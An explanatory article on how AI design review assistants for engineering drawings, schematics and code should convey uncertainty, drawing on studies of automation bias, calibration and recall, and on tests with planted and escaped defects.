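# How AI design review assistants should communicate uncertainty to engineers

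## What a design review assistant does and the ways it can be wrong

A design review assistant is an AI system that examines an engineering design and reports possible defects to an engineer. The design may consist of drawings, a three-dimensional model, calculations, a written specification or software code. Each report, called a flag, identifies one item that may be defective, and the engineer examines the item and decides whether to change it. Silence means that an item has no flag, whether or not the assistant checked it. Some flags are wrong and some unflagged items are defective, so engineers need to know how far they can rely on a flag or on silence. Communicating uncertainty means telling them this in a way that directs them to the parts of the design that need their attention.

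### How design review works

Engineers review a design before anyone spends money on building it, and what they check it against depends on the field. A circuit board reviewer checks each connection in the schematic, a diagram of the components and their electrical connections, against the component manufacturer's datasheet. In *DRCY*, Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) describe the review assistant that their company, AllSpice, offers on its design platform. They write that the schematic for a moderately complex board may show hundreds of components on dozens of pages, and that a single datasheet can run past 100 pages.

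In oil, gas and petrochemical work, process engineers check piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how pipes, valves, pumps and instruments connect. *Using artificial intelligence to find design errors in the engineering drawings* (Dzhusupova, Banotra and colleagues, 2023) describes this work at McDermott, a large plant contractor, and lists mistakes that recur across the industry. A check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction, may point the wrong way. A butterfly valve may be too close to a blind, a plate that seals off the pipe, to have room to swing. Some of these mistakes cost little to correct on paper but much more during construction, when the repair delays other work.

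*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI systems, sorts checks of construction drawings by how many documents each one needs. On a single sheet, a reviewer checks whether a note describes the thing its arrow points to. Across a drawing set, the reviewer checks whether the detail named in each cross-reference exists. Other checks compare the drawings with the written specification, or compare both with a submittal, the document in which a contractor proposes a particular product for approval. Public officials then check the design against building codes. In many places they do this by hand, and *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes the work as slow, costly and prone to error.

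If review misses a defect in a circuit board, the board needs a new manufacturing run, which Dumont and colleagues estimate costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay. Defects in structures can kill people. In March 2018, a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed onto vehicles below, killing six people and injuring ten. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated load and capacity at one joint of the truss, and that a second firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design and missed the errors. Construction Dive reported that the demand on that joint was almost double FIGG's figure.

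A weakness can also go unnoticed for decades. Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey residential tower in Florida dating from 1981, collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people, as Foreman, Estrich and Lane recount in *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse* (2026). NIST, the US standards institute, concluded that the building's margins against failure had been too narrow from the start. It attributed this to both design and construction, so a better design review could have removed only part of the problem.

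### From drawing to flag

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, set out the steps for reviewing drawings of mechanical parts. They specify a system and work through examples by hand, but have not built the software. In the perception layer, software finds the dimensions, symbols and notes on a drawing and records each one with its location, its unit and a measure of the reading's uncertainty. The cognition layer matches each reading to the requirement that applies, including the correct edition of the standard. A language model may search for candidate clauses or draft an explanation in this layer, but conventional code does the arithmetic and the logical tests. The collaboration layer gathers the findings, checks them for duplicates and contradictions, and passes anything consequential to an authorised engineer.

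One of Chen and Cheng's examples is a connecting rod whose bore holds a piston pin. The drawing gives a bore diameter between 55.070 and 55.090, a pin diameter between 54.992 and 55.000, and a declared clearance between 0.070 and 0.098. The tightest fit pairs the smallest bore with the largest pin, giving a clearance of 55.070 − 55.000 = 0.070. The loosest pairs the largest bore with the smallest pin, giving 55.090 − 54.992 = 0.098. Both results agree with the drawing. They then changed the declared maximum to 0.099, which no longer matches the calculated 0.098. Under their specification, this mismatch goes to an engineer for a decision.

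*Intelligent Power Grid Design Review via Active Perception-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model that takes both images and text does far more of the work. The model starts from an overview of the drawing, shrunk to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and picks out the regions relevant to a given design rule. The software cuts those regions from the original at full resolution, and the model lists the symbols, connections and text in each, giving every reading a confidence between 0 and 1. The model then compares the collected readings with the rule and reports each error with its location, the reasoning behind it and a certainty of high, medium or low. If two readings conflict, the model uses the one with higher confidence, or refers the conflict to a person when the two confidences are close.

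The test covered 12 substation drawings and one rule, which allows a certain measuring circuit only one connection to ground. About three quarters of the flags were right. Tan and colleagues did not report whether high-certainty flags were right more often than low-certainty ones, so engineers have no evidence yet that the certainty labels are informative.

AllSpice's assistant, DRCY, is already in commercial use. It divides a schematic into groups of related components, fetches the datasheets, and runs several copies of a reviewing model on each group. Another model reconciles their answers. The engineer receives a comment beside the drawing with a verdict for each pin, the reasoning, a link to the datasheet and a picture of the relevant place. The intended next step is much the same across products. In Autodesk's guide for developers, *Experimenting with AI-assisted Road Design Check options*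 (2026), a qualified reviewer confirms or overrides each finding and then signs off.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose an assistant flags the connecting rod's clearance. It might have misread a digit, reading 0.098 as 0.099. It might have read the digits correctly but subtracted the wrong pair of limits. Or the reading and arithmetic might both be right, but the drawing doesn't show which of two customer requirements governs the fit. An engineer would look at the drawing again in the first case, check the rule in the second, and ask someone who knows in the third.

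An assistant can misread a drawing because the image it receives is blurred or incomplete. When Dzhusupova and colleagues shrank their diagrams for processing, small symbols became so blurred that even people struggled to classify them. A printed sheet also holds less information than the designer's file, and *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test on civil engineering drawings, reports that the strongest models fail on the information that printing discards. Assistants can also fail when the images are sharp. Mankodiya and colleagues found that AI agents often failed because they never located the right sheet. The agents were very good at catching a wrong note when the text alone revealed the error, but very bad when they had to trace a line from the note to an object. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model combined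 several drawn views into broadly correct three-dimensional parts, but some had wrong depths or hole positions. The model could not reliably detect such errors in its own work.

An assistant can read a drawing correctly and still apply the wrong rule. It may use a superseded edition of a standard or overlook an exception. According to Autodesk's guide, errors also arise because software that searches a standards document first splits it into pieces, often in the middle of a table, and the assistant then misses or misreads the threshold it needs. Fixed rules written as code avoid this problem and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what somebody has written down. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of questions about mechanical drawings, tests reading a drawing and checking it against a standard under separate headings. Recognition questions cover what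 is on the sheet, reasoning questions cover what follows from several views together, and judging questions cover whether the drawing is consistent and meets the standard. This separation helps diagnose errors, though a wrong judgment may still begin with a misread dimension.

Some questions have no answer in the documents. Chen and Cheng show a parts list whose visible rows are numbered 63, 62, 60 and 59. Someone may have forgotten number 61, or an earlier revision may have removed it on purpose, and only the numbering policy and the revision history can settle which. One of the piping examples from McDermott is a bypass that keeps a standby pump warm, which the plant needs only under certain process conditions. A diagram that omits the bypass may be right or wrong depending on facts recorded elsewhere. Submittal review also involves professional judgment, on which two competent engineers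 may differ. Even a more capable model could not settle these questions from the documents alone.

A single figure such as "70% confident" merges all three sources and leaves the engineer to guess which check to make. Chen and Cheng therefore give findings separate labels for a doubtful reading, a doubtful rule, missing evidence or context, and an unresolved conflict. Their specification also lets the assistant abstain by stating explicitly that it cannot judge an item and that the engineer must. Coverage is the share of items that the assistant judges. If it abstains on 40 of 400 items, coverage is 90%.

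DRCY runs its reviewing model several times, which exposes answers that vary by chance but gives less protection against an error that all the runs share. Every run uses the same extract of the datasheet, so if that extract contains a wrong voltage, all the runs may return the same wrong verdict.

### What silence can mean

When an assistant abstains, the engineer knows to look at the item, but an assistant may also say nothing about a problem because it never checked for it. Tan and colleagues' system reads at full resolution only the regions it selects, and in their test it missed about a third of the regions that people had marked as relevant. DRCY has a mode that examines only the pages changed since the last review, and if it reaches its time limit, it posts results for the pages it has finished. The McDermott model recognised only four kinds of mistake and their correct versions, so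 the lack of a flag was no evidence that a design was free of other kinds. In all these cases, unless the assistant also reports what it checked, the engineer cannot tell whether it examined an unflagged item and found it sound.

### The terms, worked through one example

Imagine a design package with 400 checkable items, of which 20 are defective. The assistant raises 30 flags, and 12 of them are right.

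| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 362 | 370 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Precision is the share of flags that point to real defects, which here is 12 of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of real defects that the assistant flags, which here is 12 of 20, or 60%. The other 8 defects are among the 370 unflagged items, so about 2.2% of unflagged items are defective. Before the assistant ran, any item had a 5% chance of being defective, so the absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring here.

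Nobody knows how many defects a real package contains, so testers use planted defects, which are known errors they put into a design to see whether the assistant or the engineer finds them. *AEC-Bench* and *MechVQA* both include test questions that experts made this way, for example by swapping values in a specification or deleting a necessary dimension.

Automation bias is giving an automated aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants. As a result, an engineer may act on a wrong flag and alter one of the 18 sound items, or miss one of the 8 defects because it was not flagged. Complacency is checking less than the task requires because the aid seems to be handling it. Over-reliance is following the assistant when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, as when an engineer tired of false alarms dismisses one of the 12 correct flags. Cognitive forcing makes people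 think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own judgment first.

Dzhusupova and colleagues treated wrong flags as less serious than missed errors, because engineers review the output anyway, while a missed error stays in the design. This is reasonable as long as engineers have the time to examine every flag, have the confidence to reject wrong ones, and keep searching where there are no flags.

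An assistant can give each flag a confidence, which is its stated probability that the flag is right. It is calibrated if these confidences match how often its flags are right, so that about 70% of the flags given 70% are right. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the flag is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose 12 of 30 flags are right. If the assistant gives every flag 40%, it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is (12 × 0.6² + 18 × 0.4²) / 30 = 0.24. If it instead gives 80% to ten flags, of which 8 are right, and 20% to the other twenty, of which 4 are right, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its score falls to 0.16 and the engineer can start with the flags most likely to be right.

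The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an assistant gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. If a flag has a true chance *p* of being right and the assistant states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

Precision, calibration and the Brier score for the flags do not reflect the 8 hidden defects. A second package of 400 items could have 30 flags with the same confidences and the same 12 successes, but 40 defects among the unflagged items instead of 8. Those three measures would not change, but recall would drop from 60% to 23%, and the share of defects among the unflagged items would rise from 2.2% to 10.8%. An engineer who checked all 30 flags correctly would fix 12 defects in either package, but would leave 8 in the first and 40 in the second.

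## How engineers respond to flags and to silence

Reviewers find some of the defects that an assistant misses, but they also accept wrong flags and reject right ones. The assistant's flags influence how often each of these happens by affecting where reviewers look.

### Reviewers look where the flags are

The most detailed evidence comes from software. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each of which had a Java and a Python version. Some were logic errors, such as converting a number to hexadecimal in base 8 instead of base 16. Most were weaknesses of structure or documentation, such as duplicated code or a comment that did not match the code.

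The researchers asked each developer to review three programs under different conditions. For one program, the developer had only the code. For another, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. For the remaining program, the developer received a complete review, which simulated an assistant that catches every planted issue. The researchers wrote its comments, had GPT-4 rephrase them, and told the developer that the review was automatic. Some developers did not finish all three tasks, so the analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

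| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues in the final review | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
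| Minutes spent, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Developer's confidence in the review, 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but the means in the table give 81%. Both figures could be right if 89% is the average of each review's percentage, which would weight short and long reviews equally. Keeping so many comments is not in itself automation bias, because a comment can be correct even if it matters little. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the issues for severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. GPT-4 therefore made the final reviews longer mainly by adding minor points.

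Automation bias shows more clearly in the issues that developers failed to add to GPT-4's reviews. Those reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and unaided developers found a median of 50%. Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews also reported 50%. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and searched for the rest as well as unaided developers did, they would have reported about 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%. This calculation is rough, since the issues GPT-4 missed may be harder for people to find too. But it fits the conclusion of Tufano and colleagues that developers who started from GPT-4's review found barely any planted issues beyond those it contained.

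The experiment was too small to show that GPT-4 made no difference to whether developers found the serious issues. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for the program and the developer's experience, a GPT-4 review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged. But the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double, which includes both a useful gain and a real loss.

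Developers who started from an AI review also overlapped more in what they commented on. A typical review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but the unaided developers commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. In one Java program, three unaided developers raised eight issues at places where neither of the others had commented, while three developers with GPT-4's review raised three. Many engineering firms have two people check a design so that one can catch what the other misses, and the second check is less likely to do this if both start from the same flags.

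No condition saved time, and reviews with AI help took longer on average, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even with the complete review, developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for developers who wrote comments from scratch.

Developers' confidence also hardly varied. Those who had nearly every planted issue in their report rated their confidence at 3.8, and unaided developers, who typically missed half, rated theirs at 3.5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how many defects remain.

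GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably find more than 42% of the planted issues. The results would then be closer to those for the complete review, but the experiment does not show whether developers would search for the few issues that a very good assistant missed. Newer controlled evidence is scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which asked reviewers for their views on AI-written code changes, proposes controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue as future research. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the developer has finished a manual one, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

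### Why people check less when an aid is watching

Psychologists described the same pattern in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, names the two forms of automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

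Skitka's first experiment tested whether people make omission errors because they have an aid or would make them anyway. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

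The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was usually right and helped them catch events they would otherwise have missed. The aid was silent on only 6% of events. A design review assistant with a recall of 60% is silent on 40% of defects, so a similar drop in vigilance would do far more harm.

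On average, the students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Even though they underestimated the aid, they still missed events when it was silent. Telling engineers that an assistant overlooks defects may therefore correct what they believe without changing how they search.

Competition for attention helps explain this. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's students had to watch the moving target continuously, and each look at the gauges took their eyes off it. Because the aid announced most events, looking at the gauges would usually have gained them nothing. An engineer with 30 flags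 to resolve by Friday faces a similar choice, because checking unflagged sheets leaves less time for the flags, and most unflagged sheets are sound.

Limited attention also helps explain why people accept wrong flags. They may check only some of the available evidence, or see evidence against the flag and discount it. They may also look at the evidence without taking it in. For example, an engineer may read the right line of the right datasheet and still not notice that it contradicts the flag. A record that the engineer opened the datasheet would not distinguish this from a proper check.

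Skitka then tested some remedies with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. Some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither a partner nor the on-screen reminder reduced either kind of error, and requiring students to verify did not reliably help. Students who learned about the errors made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. This is probably because people can check an instruction they are given, but when the aid is silent, they don't know where to look.

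### What doctors do with prompts on images

Computer-aided detection in mammography is the closest long-studied counterpart to flags on a drawing. Software marks suspicious places on a breast X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether any of them could be cancer. Like a drawing reviewer, the radiologist searches a detailed image for small abnormalities that are usually absent. Dratsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that wrong recommendations from decision-support software made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the less experienced were more likely to follow the software. This is better evidence about wrong flags than about silence, because it concerns wrong recommendations.

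AI can make doctors much more accurate and still cause some of their errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than 2% of readings, to automation bias. Without AI, the clinicians got 12.8% of readings wrong.

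*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with the output of a working AI model beside them. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the specialists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

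With the AI's help, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. One kind of DNA test requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of 560 readings (about 7%), a participant who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with an incorrect AI estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

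The 7% is a share of all 560 readings, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong to begin with. This error couldn't occur in either case, so the rate must have been higher among the remaining readings. However, everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and experts vary from one sitting to the next, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any AI. Participants also switched from the wrong side to the right side in agreement with the AI 29 times, so more of the switches towards the AI's answer were for the worse than for the better, even though the average estimate improved. An assistant can make reviewers' estimates more accurate on average while making reviewers worse at judging which side of the pass/fail limit a design falls on.

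Rosbach and colleagues also measured how strongly the AI's number pulled on the final estimate. They fitted a statistical model of the form

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate.

When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, participants' final estimates were about 4.4 points higher, given the same earlier estimate. Such a shift is reasonable when the advice is about as good as one's own judgment. But participants also moved towards the AI when its estimate was poor, though not as far. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on participants' own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

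There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Counting only how often people followed wrong advice would have shown no effect of time pressure.

### Engineers also reject good advice

In *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people to choose the better of two metal brackets for handling a jet engine, and gave them a suggestion they believed came from an AI model. Nearly all were engineering students, and only five described themselves as working professionals. The brackets came from a public design competition, and participants could rotate each one in three dimensions, view its simulated response to load and compare its performance on a graph.

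The researchers needed to define "better" because one bracket can be lighter but less stiff than another. They first picked out every design that no other design could beat on one measure without being worse on another. They removed this group, picked out the next group in the same way, and continued until they had ranked all 381 designs. A bracket from an earlier group counted as better than one from a later group. Each participant made 30 choices between two brackets. The suggestion was correct in 15, wrong in 6 and arbitrary in the other 9, where both brackets came from the same group. The suggestions were therefore correct in 71% of the choices that had a right answer.

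The suggestions were right in 15 of 21 choices, so a perfect judge would have followed 71% of them. In the first experiment, which compared mass and deformation under load, the median participant followed 57%. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, but only 73% of the time when it was right. They typically rejected about four of the 15 correct suggestions and followed one of the six wrong ones. The second experiment added manufacturing time as a third measure. Participants followed 62% of the suggestions, still fewer than they should have, but the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was no longer significant.

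Some of this under-reliance was more reasonable than it looks. Participants chose the better bracket about 76% of the time, which made them slightly more accurate than the suggestions. Many prioritized strength because the part was for an aircraft, while the ranking weighted all the measures equally. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that low scores sometimes reflected this difference in priorities. The same can happen in design review when an assistant applies a general rule and the engineer knows why this project needs something else. If the engineer rejects the flag, a log will record the disagreement but not who was right.

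Participants responded differently to the arbitrary suggestions. In the first experiment, they followed them 78% of the time, although the suggestions were no more informative than a coin toss. They seem to have used them to break the tie when neither bracket was clearly better. In the second experiment, participants followed arbitrary suggestions only about 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Nandy and colleagues suggest that the additional measure gave people another basis for deciding, though this experiment also used different participants and different pairs of brackets. The first result suggests that an engineer without other information may treat the assistant's guess as an answer when the documents cannot settle a question, such as whether someone left a number out of a parts list on purpose.

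About half of the participants in the second experiment also saw another bracket that the model would have recommended, as an explanation of its suggestion. These examples had no detectable effect on how often people followed suggestions or chose correctly. Fifteen participants said the examples helped them understand the suggestions, and fourteen said they did not. The researchers had chosen the examples at random from brackets with the same rank as the suggested one, and one participant complained that the examples had little in common with the part. The experiment is therefore evidence against this kind of example, but it provides little evidence about explanations that point to the evidence for a particular defect.

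*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an observation by Sabouri and colleagues that developers outside the laboratory eventually kept only 52% of AI suggestions. We can't tell how much of this was under-reliance without knowing how many of the discarded suggestions were good.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

An engineer's decision to accept a flag might depend on trust in the assistant, self-confidence, or both. In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) analysed an experiment on this question with 100 mechanical engineering students. Each student tried to improve the strength-to-weight ratio of 30 trusses, which are frames of connected bars. For each truss, the student chose a change, saw the AI's suggestion, and then either accepted it or made a different change. The student then learned whether the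 final choice had helped, and rated both the AI's ability and their own. For half of the students, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 trusses and 20% of the time after that. The other half had the poor AI first.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that poor performance by the AI lowered students' confidence in it, but good performance did not raise it. Students' self-confidence was unaffected at first, but fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even when it improved. Students also drew wrong conclusions from the feedback, and so misjudged both the AI's ability and their own.

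The link between confidence and acceptance is harder to interpret. According to Nandy and colleagues, students in the truss data were less likely to accept a suggestion when, from one decision to the next, they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, which is the opposite of what one would expect. A similar experiment with chess positions gave a more intuitive result, with people who lost confidence in themselves starting to rely on poor suggestions.

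Chong and colleagues found a different pattern in the truss data when they compared students with one another over the first 20 problems instead of following each decision. With the poor AI, less self-confident students generally accepted more suggestions. With the good AI, self-confidence had no significant relationship with acceptance. Actual skill, measured by students' choices before they saw the suggestion, did not predict acceptance in either group. These are correlations among students doing one task, and the two analyses of the same data gave opposite results. They are not a good basis for designing an assistant that adjusts how firmly it words a flag to how confident an engineer seems.

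### When each failure is likely

None of these experiments tested practising engineers checking drawings. The study by Tufano and colleagues comes closest, because its participants were experienced developers reviewing realistic work for defects, although the programs were small and unfamiliar. The bracket and truss experiments involved engineering judgment, but the students were choosing between designs rather than looking for defects. How far any of these results apply to structural or process engineers is a matter of judgment.

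A heavy workload makes complacency more likely, as the attention account predicts, but complacency also occurs without one. The developers in Tufano's study had one task and no stated deadline, and they still concentrated on the lines that the AI review had picked out. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Part of the explanation may be how long it takes to check the advice. An engineer who can confirm a flag by glancing at one dimension can still do so under a deadline. If the check means tracing a load through six sheets, an engineer who is short of time may accept or dismiss the flag without checking it.

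Expertise only sometimes protects people from misusing automated advice. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less. Yet wrong advice misled even experienced radiologists, and in one aviation study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Nandy and colleagues also cite forecasting experiments in which experts were less accurate than non-experts because they discounted an algorithm's advice. Among Tufano's developers, those with more years of programming were more confident in their reviews but did not find significantly more of the planted issues. A firm should not assume that its senior engineers will avoid relying too much on an assistant or wrongly ignoring it.

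Earlier experiments that Nandy and colleagues review found that people tend to under-rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, disregarding it even if it outperforms them on average. A visible failure generally changes behaviour more than a run of correct results does, as it did for the students working on trusses. Frequent false alarms can therefore lead engineers to dismiss correct flags too.

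In design review, engineers see only some of the assistant's mistakes. When they investigate a wrong flag, they usually discover that it was wrong. When the assistant misses a defect, nothing happens until someone else finds it, perhaps on site, and by then the engineer may no longer connect it with the assistant's silence. Engineers' trust will therefore tend to follow the assistant's precision rather than its recall, which is mostly hidden in daily use. An assistant that raises a few flags, nearly all of them right, can earn a great deal of trust while missing most of the defects.

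## Measuring what the assistant catches and misses

Engineers rarely see an assistant's misses in daily work, so finding them takes a deliberate test. Accuracy, the share of all items that the assistant judges correctly, is a poor guide when defects are rare. In the example with 400 items and 20 defects, the assistant flags 12 defects and leaves 362 sound items unflagged, so its accuracy is 374 / 400, or 93.5%. A tool that never flags anything would find no defects but score 95%, because 380 of the 400 items are sound.

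### How a good score can hide misses

A high share of useful comments can be just as misleading. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI systems that review software. The researchers took real bugs with known fixes from open-source Python projects, traced each one to the code change that had introduced it, and asked the systems to review that change. This gave 174 cases, each with one known defect. Three language models judged whether each comment found the known defect, made another valid point, or was noise. The first two kinds counted as useful.

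| System | Known defects caught (mean of three judges) | Comments judged useful (mean) | Useful, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 33.7% | 72.6% | 42–98% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its own review | 33.0% | 89.8% | 80–99% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% | 58–98% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 53.3% | 26–82% |

Developers using Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, would find most of its comments worth reading but would have no way to notice that it had missed about 11 of every 12 known defects.

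The judges also disagreed widely about usefulness, with figures ranging from 58% to 98% for the same Gemini comments. Their figures for known defects caught ranged only from 7.5% to 8.6%. Whether a comment describes a documented bug is a much narrower question than whether it was worth making.

The best systems caught about a third of the known defects. They used older models and could not run the code, so a newer assistant would probably do better. But Pereira and colleagues had removed bugs that a language model classified as impossible to detect from the change itself, so that figure covers only defects that a reviewer had some chance of seeing.

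The meaning of an accuracy percentage depends on what was counted, as Seattle's trial of a permit-review tool shows. In 2025 the city tested CivCheck, which checks applications to build small homes before the applicant submits them. It uses AI to turn the documents into structured data and then applies fixed rules. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) gives an accuracy of 87% for checks of whether an application is complete and 92% for checks of whether the design complies with the code. The counts in the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* show that the two percentages measure different things.

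The 87% recall covers only the problems CivCheck was set up to find. Staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting 29 applications. CivCheck had no check for 35 of them and caught 48 of the other 55, so it found only 53% of what staff found. An applicant who fixed everything CivCheck reported could still have faced nearly half of the original objections. CivCheck also asked for four land surveys that staff had waived. In one case, the site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Whether that request counts as a wrong flag depends on whether CivCheck is tested against the written rule or the engineer's decision.

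The 92% figure measures how often CivCheck and the staff reached the same result, which was in 91.7% of 1,262 checks across 57 applications. In 6.4% of checks, CivCheck passed something that staff wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it flagged something that staff approved. The city calls the missed corrections "false positives" because it treats a pass as the positive result, so a reader who expects the usual meaning will swap the two error rates.

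Recall can't be calculated from these rates alone because it also depends on how many checks needed a correction. If staff wanted corrections in *c*% of the checks, recall was (*c* − 6.4) / *c*. If *c* was 10, CivCheck would have caught only 36% of the necessary corrections, and a tool that passed everything would have been 90% accurate. If *c* was 40, CivCheck would have caught 84%.

The city also treated a lack of feedback as implied agreement, which covered 1,176 of the 1,262 checks. Reviewers gave feedback on the other 86. But the 8.3% disagreement rate works out to about 105 disagreements, so reviewers must have let at least 19 of them pass without feedback.

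The city concluded that the breadth of the checks matters as much as their accuracy. Each review cycle takes about a month, and applicants avoid one only if the tool catches every problem that staff would have asked them to correct.

### Building a test with known defects

A more informative test begins with a list of the defect types the assistant should find and those it does not try to find. For construction drawings, the list might include wrong values, conflicts between sheets, references to nonexistent details, missing items and building code violations.

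Missing items need their own entry. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test used scientific papers rather than drawings, but a missing dimension or check valve poses the same difficulty because nothing on the page looks wrong.

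Testers should also record how serious each defect is and, separately, how easy it is to see. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors in scientific papers from subtle to blatant. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones too. In engineering, a subtle error can be deadly, as with the miscalculated joint in the Florida bridge, which both the designer and the reviewing firm missed.

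The next step is to collect past designs with escaped defects, which passed review and were found later, perhaps through a question from site or a failed test. The assistant should receive the version that the original reviewers saw, without later revisions or correspondence that would reveal the problem. Escaped defects make realistic test cases, and an assistant that catches them is finding problems that people missed. But a firm knows only about the ones that were eventually found, and it may have too few of each type.

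Planted defects can supply the additional cases a test needs. For their test on construction drawings, Mankodiya and colleagues had experts choose a place on a real sheet and edit the text there, then compared images of the page before and after to confirm that nothing else had changed. Without this check, an assistant might detect a clumsy edit instead of the engineering error. Planted defects may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and Litvak could not say how closely the planted errors resembled those in real papers. Reporting recall separately for escaped and planted defects is therefore safer.

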